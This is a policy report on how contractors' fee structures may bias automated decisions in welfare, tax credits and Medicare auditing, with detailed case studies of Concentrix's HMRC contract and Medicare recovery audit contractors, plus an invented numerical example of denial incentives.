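# How outside firms' financial interests can distort automated decisions in justice and welfare

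## How outside firms come to decide cases, and how they are paid

In May 2014 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, hired a company called Concentrix to find mistaken awards of tax credits, a benefit for low-income families. The company's fee was 3.9% of the money its work saved, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017). Under similar government contracts elsewhere, private companies run the software that flags, scores or decides cases in welfare, public health insurance, traffic enforcement and probation, and some of them earn more when the decision goes against the person. It is fairly obvious that the money could change the decisions, but much harder to establish whether it does.

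In this report, an automated decision system is software that makes, scores or filters decisions about people, with or without a human sign-off. The definition is deliberately broad. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) uses a similar one for public benefits, because a fixed table of points and a machine-learning model can fail people in much the same ways. An outside firm is a private company, separate from the government body, that builds or runs such a system. An adverse decision is any decision against the person, such as a denial, a stopped payment, a fine or stricter supervision. Many adverse decisions are correct, so this report calls one wrongful only if the rules, correctly applied to the true facts, do not support it.

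### Why agencies hire firms

HMRC had ordinary reasons for hiring an outside firm. In 2009 it had raised the number of staff who checked claims from 1,100 to 1,500, and by 2013 it estimated that it needed over 1,000 more to reach its target for error and fraud, at a time of pressure on public spending. It also wanted data skills that it had only begun to use, such as matching claims against the records of credit reference agencies. The contract was forecast to save £1.03 billion over its life, for a fee of between £55 million and £75 million. A fee that comes out of savings also appeals to an agency short of money because it does not have to find the money in advance.

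American agencies describe the same shortages. A 2025 federal law requires most states to make some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, show that they work. In KFF Health News' *States Face Another Challenge With Medicaid Work Rules*, Idaho reported 40 vacancies among the staff who decide eligibility, Pennsylvania reported nearly 400 open positions in its county offices, and New York said it needed 80 new employees. Technical skill is a separate constraint. According to GAO's *Fraud and Improper Payments* (2026), testimony from the audit office that serves Congress, agencies need good data and a skilled workforce to gain anything from using AI against fraud.

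Fergusson (2023) gathered 621 state contracts for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. In *Outsourced & Automated*, he argues that legislatures underfund agencies, vendors lobby to fill the gap, and agencies without their own experts then depend on the vendors to explain what they have bought. The savings a vendor promises can also depend on its own estimate of the problem. In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) recounts how a congressional committee found that ID.me, a company that checks identities for unemployment insurance, had baselessly overstated the amount of fraud to win more contracts.

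Firms often face little competition for this work. During the pandemic, the consulting firm Deloitte signed unemployment-system contracts worth over $410 million with at least eight states under emergency exemptions from bidding. States also use cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a master agreement and others sign up to it. Fergusson found that officials in at least 42 states had signed up to such agreements for AI products. An agency that buys this way may never negotiate the terms that matter most to the people it serves, such as who corrects an error and who pays for the correction.

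Outsourcing is not inevitable. *Public Benefits, Private Vendors* (Fergusson, 2023) gives the example of Oregon, where the department for older and disabled people has run its own digital systems since 1995 and leaves eligibility decisions to caseworkers.

### Where a firm can affect the result

A firm's influence depends on which steps of the process it controls, and several of these steps look clerical. One is choosing which people to investigate. People can lose a benefit in a review only if they are selected for one, so whoever selects them influences the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence.

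The data that outside firms supply matters just as much. Thomson Reuters sells states a fraud-detection product that, according to Fergusson, draws on location services, credit agencies, social media and the databases of other data brokers. People judged by such a system did not provide that information and often don't know it exists. An old address in a commercial file can make it look as if someone lives with a partner they haven't declared.

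Many systems produce a score or a probability, so somebody also has to choose the cut-off above which the decision goes against the person. Fergusson calls this setting "programmed risk tolerance" and lists it among the things a system's accuracy depends on. The setting is a choice between two kinds of mistake, though it can look like a technical parameter. A false positive is an eligible person whom the system marks as ineligible, and a false negative is an ineligible person whom it lets through. For a given system and given data, lowering the cut-off produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, and raising it does the reverse.

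A human reviewer may check the score before a decision is made. How much protection this gives depends on the reviewer's time, information and employer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn of automation bias, the habit of relying on a program's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer on the firm's payroll may have even less reason to resist that habit.

The last step is the appeal, where a firm that reconsiders its own decisions has some control over how many are overturned. Concentrix did this at the first stage of challenge, with an independent tribunal available after that. California's legislators evidently saw the danger in parking cases. Under the provision in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), a contractor that supplies hearing examiners must be paid a fixed monthly rate or a fee per notice processed, with no incentive tied to the number of notices upheld or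 the fines collected. The state goes further for traffic cameras. The 2025 text in CounselStack's *§ 21455.9* (2025) forbids local authorities to let the equipment's supplier oversee signal timing or run the controls that ensure drivers receive only citations the authority has approved.

### What each form of pay rewards

A contingency fee is pay that depends on the result, usually a percentage of money saved, recovered or fined.

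A firm paid a share of savings earns more when it makes adverse decisions, especially large ones. Its pay also depends on what the contract counts as a saving. HMRC counted both money recovered and future overpayments prevented, and the second can only be estimated because those payments were never made. Such an estimate counts a wrongly stopped payment as a saving, just like a rightly stopped one, until someone reverses the decision. The American government uses this form of pay in WISeR, a pilot in which firms with AI tools review certain treatments before Medicare, the public insurance for older people, will pay for them. According to the official description, quoted in CEPR's *Expose the Heist*, the firms receive a percentage of the savings from care that their reviews avert. Kevin Mehta, a health-technology consultant interviewed for Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays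 Access to Care for Americans*, called the pay design "structurally biased".

A firm that receives a share of fines is paid in real cash, but each case is small, so it earns more when it detects more violations, reviewers reject fewer of them, and more fines are collected. For traffic cameras, California prohibits paying the supplier by the number of citations or as a percentage of the revenue (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024).

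A firm paid per person per month earns more the longer each person stays. If it supervises people on probation, it may earn nothing extra from a harsh decision on a given day, so the decisions to watch are those about who enters the programme, who leaves and who has to start again. A fee per search has a different effect. RentGrow screens tenants for the housing authority in Washington, D.C., and its price list in Fergusson runs from $1 for a rental payment history to $18 for a national criminal check. The firm collects the same amount whether the applicant passes or fails, so it gains from more checks but not from more rejections.

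A fixed fee gives a firm a reason to spend as little as possible on the work. Iowa capped the initial price of its fraud-detection system from Thomson Reuters at $45,000, and under a cap like that, every extra hour of testing reduces the firm's profit. The firm has no direct stake in denials, but it does benefit from renewal, and states often use contract amendments to extend a system for more years and more money. If the agency judges the system by the money it saves, a fixed fee can therefore also reward adverse decisions, though more slowly and with nothing in the contract to show it.

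A firm that bills by the hour for changes to a system earns more when the system needs more changes. Deloitte estimated that 35 change requests for Georgia's benefits eligibility system in 2023 involved more than 104,000 hours of work, according to documents KFF Health News obtained through a records request. Georgia's human services department attributed the changes to new federal and state policies and to business needs. New rules can be lucrative for firms with such contracts. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* puts the cost of adapting systems to the 2025 law at $45.6 million or more in five states. The federal government covers 90% of what states spend to develop Medicaid eligibility systems and 75% of the running costs, so states have little reason to haggle. A firm paid this way has no financial interest in denying anyone benefits, but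 it also has little incentive to get everything right the first time if the agency pays for repairs.

### The agency has interests too

The contractor can easily get the blame for what its client wanted. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that agencies give cutting programme costs as one of their reasons for adopting these systems, and in some cases a system that makes benefits harder to get is doing what the agency bought it to do. HMRC's target covered only overpayments. Gilman finds the same bias against paying claimants in American agencies, and quotes a former caseworker who said that staff could lose their jobs for approving too much but faced no repercussions for denying people benefits they were due.

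Cities and counties likewise keep fines. A California bill from the 2021–2022 session, in LegiScan-placeholder

LegiScan's *CA SB735* would have forbidden an agency proposing speed cameras from considering revenue beyond its actual costs. That rule addresses only the agency's motive, while the ban on paying suppliers per citation addresses only the firm's.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and they show how far apart a firm's interest and the public's can lie. Suppose that stopping an ineligible claim is worth $1,000 to the public, and that stopping an eligible one does $3,000 of harm, both figures net of administrative costs. Let *p* be the probability that a given claim is ineligible. Stopping the claim does more good than harm when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

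1,000*p* > 3,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* > 0.75.

The right cut-off is therefore a 75% probability of ineligibility. Below that, the agency should pay the claim or look for better evidence.

Now let a firm decide. It earns $100 for each denial and spends $20 on it. The contract contains a clawback, a rule that takes back the fee when a reviewer reverses the decision. Suppose that reviewers reverse 10% of wrongful denials and never reverse a correct one. The chance that the firm loses its fee is then 10% of the chance that the denial was wrong, and its expected profit from a denial is

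100 − 20 − 0.10 × (1 − *p*) × 100 = 80 − 10(1 − *p*).

Even when the claimant is certainly eligible (*p* = 0), this comes to $70. Denying always pays.

A system that looks reasonable can still flag mostly eligible claims. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 claims, 500 are ineligible. The software catches 400 of these and wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 eligible claims. Only about 30% of the flagged claims are ineligible, because eligible claims far outnumber ineligible ones. Denying a claim that has a 30% chance of being ineligible costs the public $1,800 on average and earns the firm $73.

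To bring the firm back to the right cut-off, the agency can add a penalty *F* for each reversal, on top of the lost fee. If *r* is the share of wrongful denials that reviewers reverse, the firm should break even exactly at *p* = 0.75:

80 = *r* × 0.25 × (100 + *F*), which gives *F* = 320/*r* − 100.

The penalty has to be $3,100, or 31 times the fee, if *r* is 10%, but $540 is enough if *r* is 50%. The table also shows some cases where the agency relies on the clawback alone or guesses *r* wrongly.

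| Wrongful denials reversed | Penalty beyond the lost fee | The firm profits from denying when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0% (it always profits) |
| 100% | none | 20% |
| 10% | $3,100 | 75% |
| 50% | $540 | 75% |
| 10% | $540 | 0% (it always profits) |
| 50% | $3,100 | 95% |

With only a clawback, the firm would gain by denying claims that were 79% likely to be valid, even if reviewers caught every wrongful denial. A penalty that is too high, however, leads the firm to let through many claims it should stop.

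Agencies do not observe *r*, because they do not know which denials were wrongful. They observe an overturn rate, which is the share of all decisions, or of challenged decisions, that reviewers reverse. If few people challenge decisions, *r* can be tiny even when the overturn rate among challenged decisions is high. *r* is lowest for people who are too ill, too busy or too confused to appeal, so the firm's incentive to deny is strongest in their cases.

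In the example, an agency that counted every stopped claim as a saving and ignored the harm to eligible people would choose the same rule as the firm, even without a contractor.

### Errors that nobody corrects

This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the firm's software has two faults. One wrongly denies 1,000 eligible people, and the other misses 1,000 ineligible ones. On the original terms, with the clawback and no penalty, the missed cases cost the firm $80,000 in lost profit, so someone will notice the shortfall and look for the cause. The wrongful denials bring in $70,000, so there is no shortfall to investigate, although they do $3 million of harm to the public and the missed cases only $1 million. After a few years of honest maintenance, the remaining errors will mostly be those that favour the firm. Software that learns from the results the firm is paid for could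 develop the same bias without anyone intending it.

A firm that gains nothing from a denial can still do similar harm if it faces few consequences for its mistakes. Gilman describes benefits vendors who code carelessly because they face no consequences for it, and who often win further contracts. WUSF (2025), covering a Senate inquiry into the companies that build Medicaid eligibility systems, noted that malfunctions in systems run by Deloitte can take years to fix. Such delays harm people however the firm is paid, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing the harm to a fee.

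### Incentive, error and causation

Three claims about these contracts each need their own evidence: that the firm had an incentive to decide against people, that its decisions were wrong, and that the incentive caused the errors. Critics of the contracts tend to treat these as a single claim.

The contract usually shows what incentive a firm has, if one reads the clawbacks, penalties and renewal terms as well as the headline percentage. Mehta's criticism of WISeR is a claim about incentives, and it may well be right even if every denial so far has been correct.

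Measuring error requires the case files, because someone has to compare the decisions with the rules and the true facts. Reversals on appeal are only a rough substitute, since people may win with documents the first decision-maker never saw, or may never appeal.

Causation is the hardest to show, because wrongful decisions also occur where no firm earns anything from them. KFF Health News found allegations of similar eligibility errors in several state systems that Deloitte runs without a fee per denial. Deloitte says that it found no anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities, and that the states own the systems. HMRC later matched Child Benefit claims against airline data in a project of its own. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the project had insufficient governance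 and did not consider the impact on claimants. Attributing errors to a fee requires evidence that there would have been fewer of them under different pay. For example, mistakes might favour the outcome the firm is paid for more often than they do in comparable work without that fee, or decisions might change when the contract changes but the caseload does not.

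## Concentrix and British tax credits, 2014 to 2016

Concentrix began checking tax credit claims in November 2014 and had lost the work by November 2016. Three parliamentary committees and the National Audit Office examined the contract, leaving an unusually full public record of how the firm decided cases and what it earned.

### From the first scan to the letter

HMRC paid tax credits based on an estimate of each household's income and circumstances, and claimants had to renew each year between April and July by reporting the actual details. Concentrix did most of its work at renewal. HMRC first scanned the claims for features often found in past claims with wrong awards, then passed the matches to the firm. In 2016 it sent Concentrix about 1.6 million records, when some 4.4 million families received tax credits.

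Concentrix then ran a second scan that removed duplicates and compared the remaining records with data from credit reference agencies, which keep files on people's borrowing and financial ties. This left 324,000 people to write to. Philip Cassidy, the firm's senior vice president, said in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) that he had expected about 21% of these claims to involve error or fraud, which means the firm expected roughly four in five letters to go to people whose claims were correct.

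The checks covered childcare costs, working hours and undeclared partners, and the checks for undeclared partners produced the best-known mistakes. Couples have to claim tax credits jointly, so a person who lives with a partner but claims alone has made the wrong kind of claim. Mark Oatridge, the firm's commercial manager, told the committee that the data suppliers looked for joint bank accounts, utility bills, phone bills and other financial ties at the claimant's address. If there was evidence that someone had been single for the past twelve months, their record was removed from the list, as happened with 275,000 records.

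This kind of matching can show that records link two people to the same address, but not that they lived there at the same time or as a couple. One claimant lost his payments because a previous tenant's name still appeared in records for his home. Another did have an adult living with her, as the letter alleged, but it was her daughter, who had just turned 18. An MP described a woman in Scotland whom Concentrix suspected of living with RS McColl, a chain of shops. The twelve-month test also didn't help people who had only just separated, who include people fleeing violent partners, as Helen Goodman MP pointed out in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016).

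### Thirty days to prove a negative

A doubtful match is a fair reason to question a claimant, but these matches did so much damage because claimants had to disprove them. Under the Tax Credits Act 2002, HMRC needed reasonable grounds to believe an award was wrong before it could change it in the middle of the year. At renewal, the burden shifted to the claimant. HMRC was settling last year's award and setting the next one, and the law treated this much like a fresh claim, in which the claimant has to supply the facts and satisfy the decision-maker. That works tolerably well when the claimant has to prove a childcare bill, but hardly anyone has a document proving that they don't live with a stranger.

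The letter gave claimants 30 days to send evidence. Under a policy that Concentrix had taken over from HMRC, the letter did not name the suspected partner, though staff would give the name to anyone who phoned. Concentrix had a target of answering 90% of calls within five minutes, but according to the National Audit Office, it answered only 4.8% within that time in July 2015 and 35% in August 2016.

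Sarah Broome, a single mother, told MPs that Concentrix first contacted her by phone. The caller said her address was financially linked to a man she had never heard of, agreed it sounded like a mistake, and asked for bank statements and bills. She posted them. At the end of August her payments stopped because the firm had no record of receiving anything, and HMRC wrote to say she owed just over £8,000 in overpayments. She tried to ring and got the engaged tone more than 70 times in one day. She had to send her documents three more times and went six weeks without tax credits.

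When evidence didn't arrive or didn't convince Concentrix, the firm entered a decision and HMRC's system cut or stopped the award. HMRC sampled decisions every month for quality, but Nick Lodge, one of its directors general, accepted that nobody at HMRC checked individual decisions before the money stopped. The claimant then had 30 days to request, with new evidence if they had it, a mandatory reconsideration, which is a review required before any appeal to a tribunal. Until September 2016, Concentrix carried out these reviews itself.

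HMRC also automatically ended the awards of people who failed to renew by 31 July, including 94,000 people Concentrix had written to. The audit office counts these cases separately from the firm's own decisions, although the two would have been hard to tell apart for people whose payments had stopped.

### What Concentrix earned, and for what

HMRC initially paid Concentrix 3.9% of savings, a rate that could rise to 6.9% if savings passed certain thresholds. In May 2015 Concentrix complained that the contract was unprofitable, and in October 2015 HMRC raised the rate to 11% of all savings.

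HMRC paid only for the share of decisions that met its quality standard, so if 90% of a month's sample passed, the firm got 90% of its commission. The October terms added deductions for slow handling of calls and post, capped at 10% of commission. In total, HMRC deducted £2.8 million for poor quality and £0.7 million for poor service. The service deductions were about 3% of the commission HMRC paid, which gave the firm little financial reason to hire more people to answer phones.

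"Quality" also had a narrow meaning. A decision passed if staff had followed HMRC's procedures and worked out the award correctly from the evidence they had. If a claimant's tenancy agreement was still unopened in the post, staff could follow the procedures and wrongly stop her award, and the decision would still pass. Cassidy told MPs that "we only get paid for making correct decisions". The contract supports a weaker claim, that the firm was paid for decisions that followed the procedures and that no reviewer later reversed.

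Concentrix probably earned commission when a claimant never replied, though the audit office did not state this outright. The audit office lists a missing reply among the grounds for changing an award. Commission was a percentage of savings, and the only cases the office describes as unpaid are those with an overturned decision. If so, Concentrix earned as much from a person who never saw the letter and never complained as from a proven overclaim of the same size. The committee's chairman asked Cassidy whether the savings came from real fraud and error or from people who had given up, and how many cases the firm had referred for prosecution. Cassidy was not aware of any referrals.

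When the contract ended, HMRC waived part of the clawback on reversed decisions, letting Concentrix keep £6.9 million as part of the settlement. If the firm earned all of that at 11% of savings, the money corresponds to about £63 million of savings that never existed.

HMRC paid Concentrix £32.5 million in total. In return it got an officially estimated £193 million, compared with an original forecast of about £1 billion. The estimate subtracts £30 million for checks that HMRC's own staff did not carry out while they dealt with the contract's problems. Concentrix met 104 of 242 monthly performance indicators between November 2014 and September 2015. The firm said that it lost £20.5 million on the contract.

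### One third or nine tenths

The audit office found that reviewers reversed 32% of Concentrix's adverse decisions. Government Business' *MPs criticise tax credit benefit cuts*, which reported the Work and Pensions Committee's findings, put the reversal rate at 90% "on first appeal". The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of all adverse decisions and the second is a share of only those appealed, so the 90% does not mean that nine in ten of all cuts were wrong.

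Over the contract, Concentrix investigated 948,000 cases and changed or stopped 108,000 awards, or about 12% by the audit office's calculation. Claimants asked for reconsideration in 42,000 of those cases and won about 35,000. Reviewers therefore reversed 32% of all adverse decisions and 85% of those challenged.

The 90% covers only challenged decisions from the 2016 renewals. Jon Thompson, HMRC's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee "just over 90%" in late October, while HMRC was still working through the requests. Two weeks earlier he had told the other committee 73%, which covered challenged decisions from the start of the contract to the end of September 2016. Taxation's *HMRC agrees changes to checking process* (2017) puts the figure for claimants who had challenged a cut at 87% by February 2017. It reports 36,000 challenges to 59,000 decisions, the same number of awards that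 the audit office found were changed in the 2016 renewals. If 87% of the 36,000 challenges succeeded, reviewers reversed about 53% of all the adverse decisions in that round, a figure that seldom came up in the argument.

| Share reversed | Of which decisions | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | all awards changed or stopped | whole contract |
| 85% | only those challenged | whole contract |
| 73% | only those challenged | to September 2016 |
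| just over 90% | only those challenged and already reviewed | 2016 renewals, at late October 2016 |
| 87% | only those challenged | 2016 renewals, at February 2017 |
| about 53% | all awards changed or stopped | 2016 renewals, at February 2017 |

Lodge argued that most people did not ask for a reconsideration, so most decisions must have been correct. The chairman replied that people might be frightened or not know how to appeal. Taxation's *HMRC goes extra mile* (2017) reports that HMRC later checked 31,175 of the unchallenged decisions and was concerned enough about 5,000 of them (16%) to contact the claimant. Contacting a claimant did not mean the decision was reversed, and HMRC was checking its own contractor's work, but the result suggests that the unchallenged decisions were much more reliable than the challenged ones, though a substantial share may still have been wrong.

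Many reversals rested on new documents, though in a fair number of cases the claimant had apparently sent them the first time.

### Did the fee cause the errors?

The Independent reported the Work and Pensions Committee's finding that Concentrix and HMRC both used a "strike rate", in which a cut to someone's benefit counted as a strike. The Social Security Advisory Committee had warned in July 2016 that Concentrix staff had an incentive not to overturn the firm's decisions, because each reversal reduced the firm's revenue.

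The reconsideration figures partly support that warning. Claimants won roughly 70% of reconsiderations in 2015, when Concentrix reviewed its own decisions, and about 86% in 2016, when HMRC took over the reviews partway through the year. But the cases were different, and by then HMRC was in a hurry to restore people's payments. Concentrix also conceded about seven in ten challenges in 2015, which would be unlikely if it were determined to keep its fees.

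A better comparison is the pilot HMRC ran before the contract, between March and July 2013, with a company called Transactis, which it paid a fixed fee. Transactis investigated 16,569 cases and recommended stopping 5,430 awards and amending another 3,422. HMRC's evaluation found that 70% of Transactis's decisions were accurate, and a separate contractor answered only 68% of the calls. So HMRC had already seen many wrong decisions and unanswered calls in outsourced work that paid no commission. According to Lodge, Concentrix mostly scored in the 90s on a similar measure of accuracy after October 2015, although it reached its 97% target in only one month. The comparison is loose, since the pilot was short and covered only claims about children and childcare. Still, it goes against the idea that the percentage fee caused the bad decisions.

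The number of adverse decisions also fits poorly with the idea that Concentrix was simply chasing commission. It changed 38,858 awards in the 2015 renewals, against a plan of 60,420, and 59,059 in 2016, against a plan of 97,679. From May to July 2016 it closed an average of 6,200 cases a week, when it had planned for 30,000. Claimants who hadn't replied would have been the obvious place to start for a firm seeking commission, because their files contained nothing to read, but the audit office found that Concentrix had fallen behind on these cases as well.

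Concentrix plainly had too few staff. Its call centre peaked at 146 full-time staff in 2016, against a planned 189. It had first estimated about 8,000 calls a week, but in the week of 15 August it received 48,000 and left 19,000 unanswered. In June its subcontractor opened, scanned and returned only 32% of letters within 15 working days, and by the end of August more than 129,000 cases contained evidence that Concentrix had not dealt with within 30 days. Caseworkers could not tell an unscanned letter from one that was never sent, which probably explains a good part of the wrongful decisions, including some where the claimant swore that they had sent everything in May.

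The incentive may also explain some of the understaffing, though. A firm that earns a share of savings and is losing money has good reason to spend less on handling calls and post. If some eligible people lose their awards as a result and don't challenge the decision, the firm keeps its commission. The payment terms could therefore have led to wrongful decisions even if nobody at Concentrix wanted them. But unanswered calls and unopened post also slowed the firm's work and reduced its revenue, and it's unclear which effect was larger.

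IT failures added to the problems in August 2016 and kept people waiting for their money, but they came too late to explain why Concentrix had picked the wrong people in the spring. On 11 August a routine update locked the firm's staff out of claimants' records for 26 hours. An HMRC update had already blocked changes to childcare cases. From 16 August Concentrix could not reinstate awards, so HMRC had to restore about 4,000 on its behalf.

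Concentrix said savings were poor because there was less fraud and error to find than HMRC had promised, and the figures partly support this. HMRC estimated that error and fraud fell from 8.1% of tax credit spending in 2010–11 to 4.7% in 2013–14, before the contract began. HMRC blamed the late start and the small number of cases worked, both of which also happened. A shortage of wrong claims would tempt a firm on commission to stretch the evidence. It would also raise the share of flagged people who were eligible, even if the firm resisted that temptation.

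The rise in the fee ought to provide a test, because the 2015 renewals took place on the old terms and the 2016 renewals at the new rate of 11%.

| | 2015 renewals | 2016 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on savings | 3.9% (up to 6.9%) | 11% |
| People Concentrix wrote to | 259,116 | 324,351 |
| Awards changed or stopped | 38,858 (15%) | 59,059 (18%) |
| Requests for reconsideration | 7,710 | 34,759 |

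Reviewers reversed about 5,500 adverse decisions in 2015, or around one in seven, and about 29,500 in 2016, or around one in two. Much of the increase came from more people asking for a reconsideration. Only a fifth of those with an adverse decision asked for one in 2015, compared with well over half in 2016. By then, claimants were advising each other on Facebook and the issue had reached Parliament.

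The firm's support and workload changed along with its fee. In the month it raised the commission, HMRC withdrew 45 of the experts who had been helping the firm's staff, as it had always planned to. It also sent the firm more than twice as many records for the 2016 renewals.

Even the share of adverse decisions is uncertain. Concentrix left 181,000 of the 2016 cases unfinished, and excluding them raises the share from 18% to about 41%. Elsewhere, the audit office puts the number of cases "varied" in the 2016 process at only about 20,700, possibly on a narrower definition, which would lower the 41% to 14%. Depending on the count, the firm either became far harsher after its fee rose or did not change at all. Settling this would require monthly decisions on comparable claims before and after October 2015, which the published figures do not include.

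### HMRC takes the work back

HMRC stopped sending Concentrix new cases on 7 September 2016. Six days later it announced that it would not extend the contract, and in November the two sides ended it early. An average of 670 HMRC staff a week worked to clear the backlog. *HMRC and Concentrix plunged tax credit claimants into 'humiliating hardship'* (McFaul, 2016) summarised the Work and Pensions Committee's view that both organisations were complicit in the unfair decisions. Each tended to blame the other. Concentrix maintained that it had followed the contract and that HMRC had given it faulty data and "wildly optimistic targets", as The Independent put it.

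Thompson at first gave MPs a mixed view of the fee, saying that the incentives had failed claimants but that a chancellor might well be pleased with the return. By April 2017 HMRC had accepted that payment by results was "wholly wrong for this type of service", in the words of the Public Accounts Committee's report as quoted in Revenuebenefits' *Public Accounts Committee report Concentrix*. *HMRC ‘woefully ill equipped’ for Concentrix deal, MPs say* (Dunton, 2017) reports that the committee called the outcome "entirely predictable". These judgements concern how HMRC designed the contract and do not depend on whether the commission changed any decisions.

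HMRC decided not to hire another contractor because it concluded that the risks to customer service outweighed the benefits. It took on 243 of Concentrix's staff to do checks in-house. It planned to use its existing process, so removing the commission did not change the burden of proof at renewal. The Work and Pensions Committee had criticised that process too, calling it a "decision making system stacked against" claimants (quoted in Tax Adviser's *Tax credit compliance processes*).

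## Medicare's recovery auditors: payment by share of money recovered

Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with long-term disabilities. It covers 70 million people and cost nearly $1 trillion in 2025, according to KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hires private firms called recovery audit contractors to search for errors in claims it has already paid. Their fee is a percentage of the amount they correct.

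The terms are much the same as in HMRC's contract with Concentrix, but the adverse decisions here go against hospitals, doctors and equipment suppliers, after the patient has been treated. A hospital has billing staff and often lawyers, so it is much more likely to challenge a wrongful decision than a parent whose tax credits have stopped. The firm therefore faces a greater risk of having its fee clawed back.

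### How the auditors find errors

In an automated review, software finds the error from the claims data, and nobody opens the patient's medical record. In what CMS calls a complex review, software picks out a suspicious claim, then a nurse or medical coder working for the firm requests the record, reads it and decides whether Medicare paid the wrong amount. Little of the money recovered in fiscal year 2022 came from automated reviews, according to CMS's *Appendices* to its report to Congress.

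| Overpayments collected, fiscal year 2022 | Automated review | Complex review |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 37,592 | 171,178 |
| Money collected | $6.2 million | $458.5 million |
| Average per claim | $165 | $2,679 |

The software therefore matters mainly because it selects which records staff read. A firm on commission has good reason to select them carefully, since it earns nothing from a record without an error. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) reports that in 2011, 57% of manual reviews ended with no finding, 37% found an overpayment and 6% found that Medicare had paid too little. The firms therefore did not deny everything they reviewed, though their staff could still have decided close cases in the way that earned a fee.

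A payment for necessary treatment can still be an overpayment. Medicare counts a payment as improper if the paperwork doesn't support it, and a missing signature can be enough. Missing or insufficient documents account for 68% of improper payments in traditional Medicare, where the government pays providers directly, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. An auditor can earn the same fee on a badly documented hospital stay as on an unnecessary one.

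### The fee and its conditions

Congress ordered a three-year trial in 2003 and made the programme permanent and nationwide in 2006. The law allows CMS to pay the firms only out of money they recover, and requires it to pay them on a contingency basis for collecting overpayments. CMS would therefore need a new law to pay them a fixed fee for that work. It has more freedom over what to pay for finding underpayments.

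CMS has changed the conditions around the fee. During the trial, a firm had to return its fee if the provider won at the first stage of appeal, but could keep it if the provider won later. This rewarded decisions that could survive the first appeal, even if they were later overturned. The national programme required firms to return the fee if the provider won at any stage. CMS also set uniform limits on how many records a firm could request from a provider, which it had previously left to the firms. Auditors bear the cost of reading more records, but hospitals must pay to find and copy them, and a commission gives auditors no reason to consider that expense.

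By the early 2010s the fee was between 9% and 12.5% of the money reclaimed after appeals, depending on the firm. CMS later tightened the terms again for its next round of contracts. It postponed the fee until the second stage of appeal was over, required accuracy of at least 95%, and set a 10% limit on first-stage reversals, excluding denials for missing documents. Because the fee is postponed, a firm can no longer finance its work with commission from doubtful decisions while the appeals are pending. The accuracy conditions also put the firm's contract at risk, so it can lose more from a wrongful decision than the fee on that claim, which is all that a clawback would take.

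The 2022 accounts show where the money went:

| Fiscal year 2022 | Millions of dollars | Share of overpayments collected |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments collected | 464.7 | 100% |
| Underpayments restored to providers | 41.9 | 9% |
| Overturned at the first stage of appeal | 115.7 | 25% |
| Auditors' fees | 72.9 | 16% |
| CMS's administrative costs | 13.4 | 3% |
| Returned to Medicare's trust funds | 220.7 | 47% |

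The 25% is a share of all the money collected, whether or not the provider appealed, and it excludes anything reversed after the first of the five appeal stages. It measures dollars rather than decisions, so it can't be compared directly with the 10% limit or the 32% of Concentrix's decisions that reviewers reversed. Some of the reversals may also concern money collected in earlier years. Still, 25% is a large share to be reversed at the first stage.

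### Short hospital stays and the appeals backlog

The programme was small until 2011, when Medicare directed the auditors to look for unnecessary hospital admissions. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, based mainly on the diagnosis and largely regardless of length. Short stays were therefore very profitable, with a ratio of payment to cost twice that of longer stays. This also gave hospitals a financial incentive to admit patients who did not need to be admitted.

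The money the auditors reclaimed from hospitals rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012. At the peak, they reclaimed about $1 million a year from the average hospital, or 3% of its Medicare inpatient revenue. Judging whether someone needed to be in hospital is much harder than checking whether a bill contains the wrong code, and hospitals disputed the auditors' judgments.

Appeals go first to the company that processes Medicare claims in the region, and only at the third stage to an administrative law judge. *Educational needs of medical practitioners about medical billing*, a review of research on how doctors learn to bill, cites a commentator who says the health department conceded that clearing the queue for a judge would take more than ten years. The same commentator says judges overturned over half of the decisions against practitioners. Both figures cover Medicare appeals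 in general, and the second covers only cases that reached a judge, so neither gives an error rate for the recovery auditors. But a right of appeal helps a hospital much less if it has to wait a decade for a judge to hear its case.

In August 2014 Medicare offered to return part of the disputed money to hospitals that dropped their appeals. In her main calculation, Shi assumes that hospitals got back 68% of what the auditors had reclaimed. She says Medicare had already paid the firms' commission by then, and she leaves that cost unchanged. Her figures imply that the fees came to about 12% of the money reclaimed but 38% of what Medicare kept after the settlement. The settlement also left the disputed claims without a ruling, so nobody will know how many denials were wrongful.

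### Maggie Shi's study

Shi, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what Medicare got from this auditing. Her 2024 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* is the best evidence in this report that auditors paid on commission can do a lot of good.

Auditors go where they expect to find errors, so Shi could not simply compare heavily audited hospitals with others. Four firms each covered a separate region of the country, and some audited far more than others. In 2011 the average hospital in the West had 3.3% of its admissions audited, against 1.4% in the South. Shi used these differences by taking 510 hospitals within 100 miles of a border between regions and comparing each with its neighbours on the other side, before and after the expansion of 2011. To keep a hospital's own peculiarities from affecting the results, she predicted its audit rate from the rate at other hospitals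 in the same state.

Raising the 2011 audit rate by one percentage point, a little under half the average rate, reduced admissions by 1.1% that year and 1.9% in 2012. Stays of two days or less fell by 4.6% in 2012. Hospitals also reduced admissions more for the diagnoses with the highest rates of payment error, which suggests that the audits changed hospitals' behavior roughly as Medicare intended.

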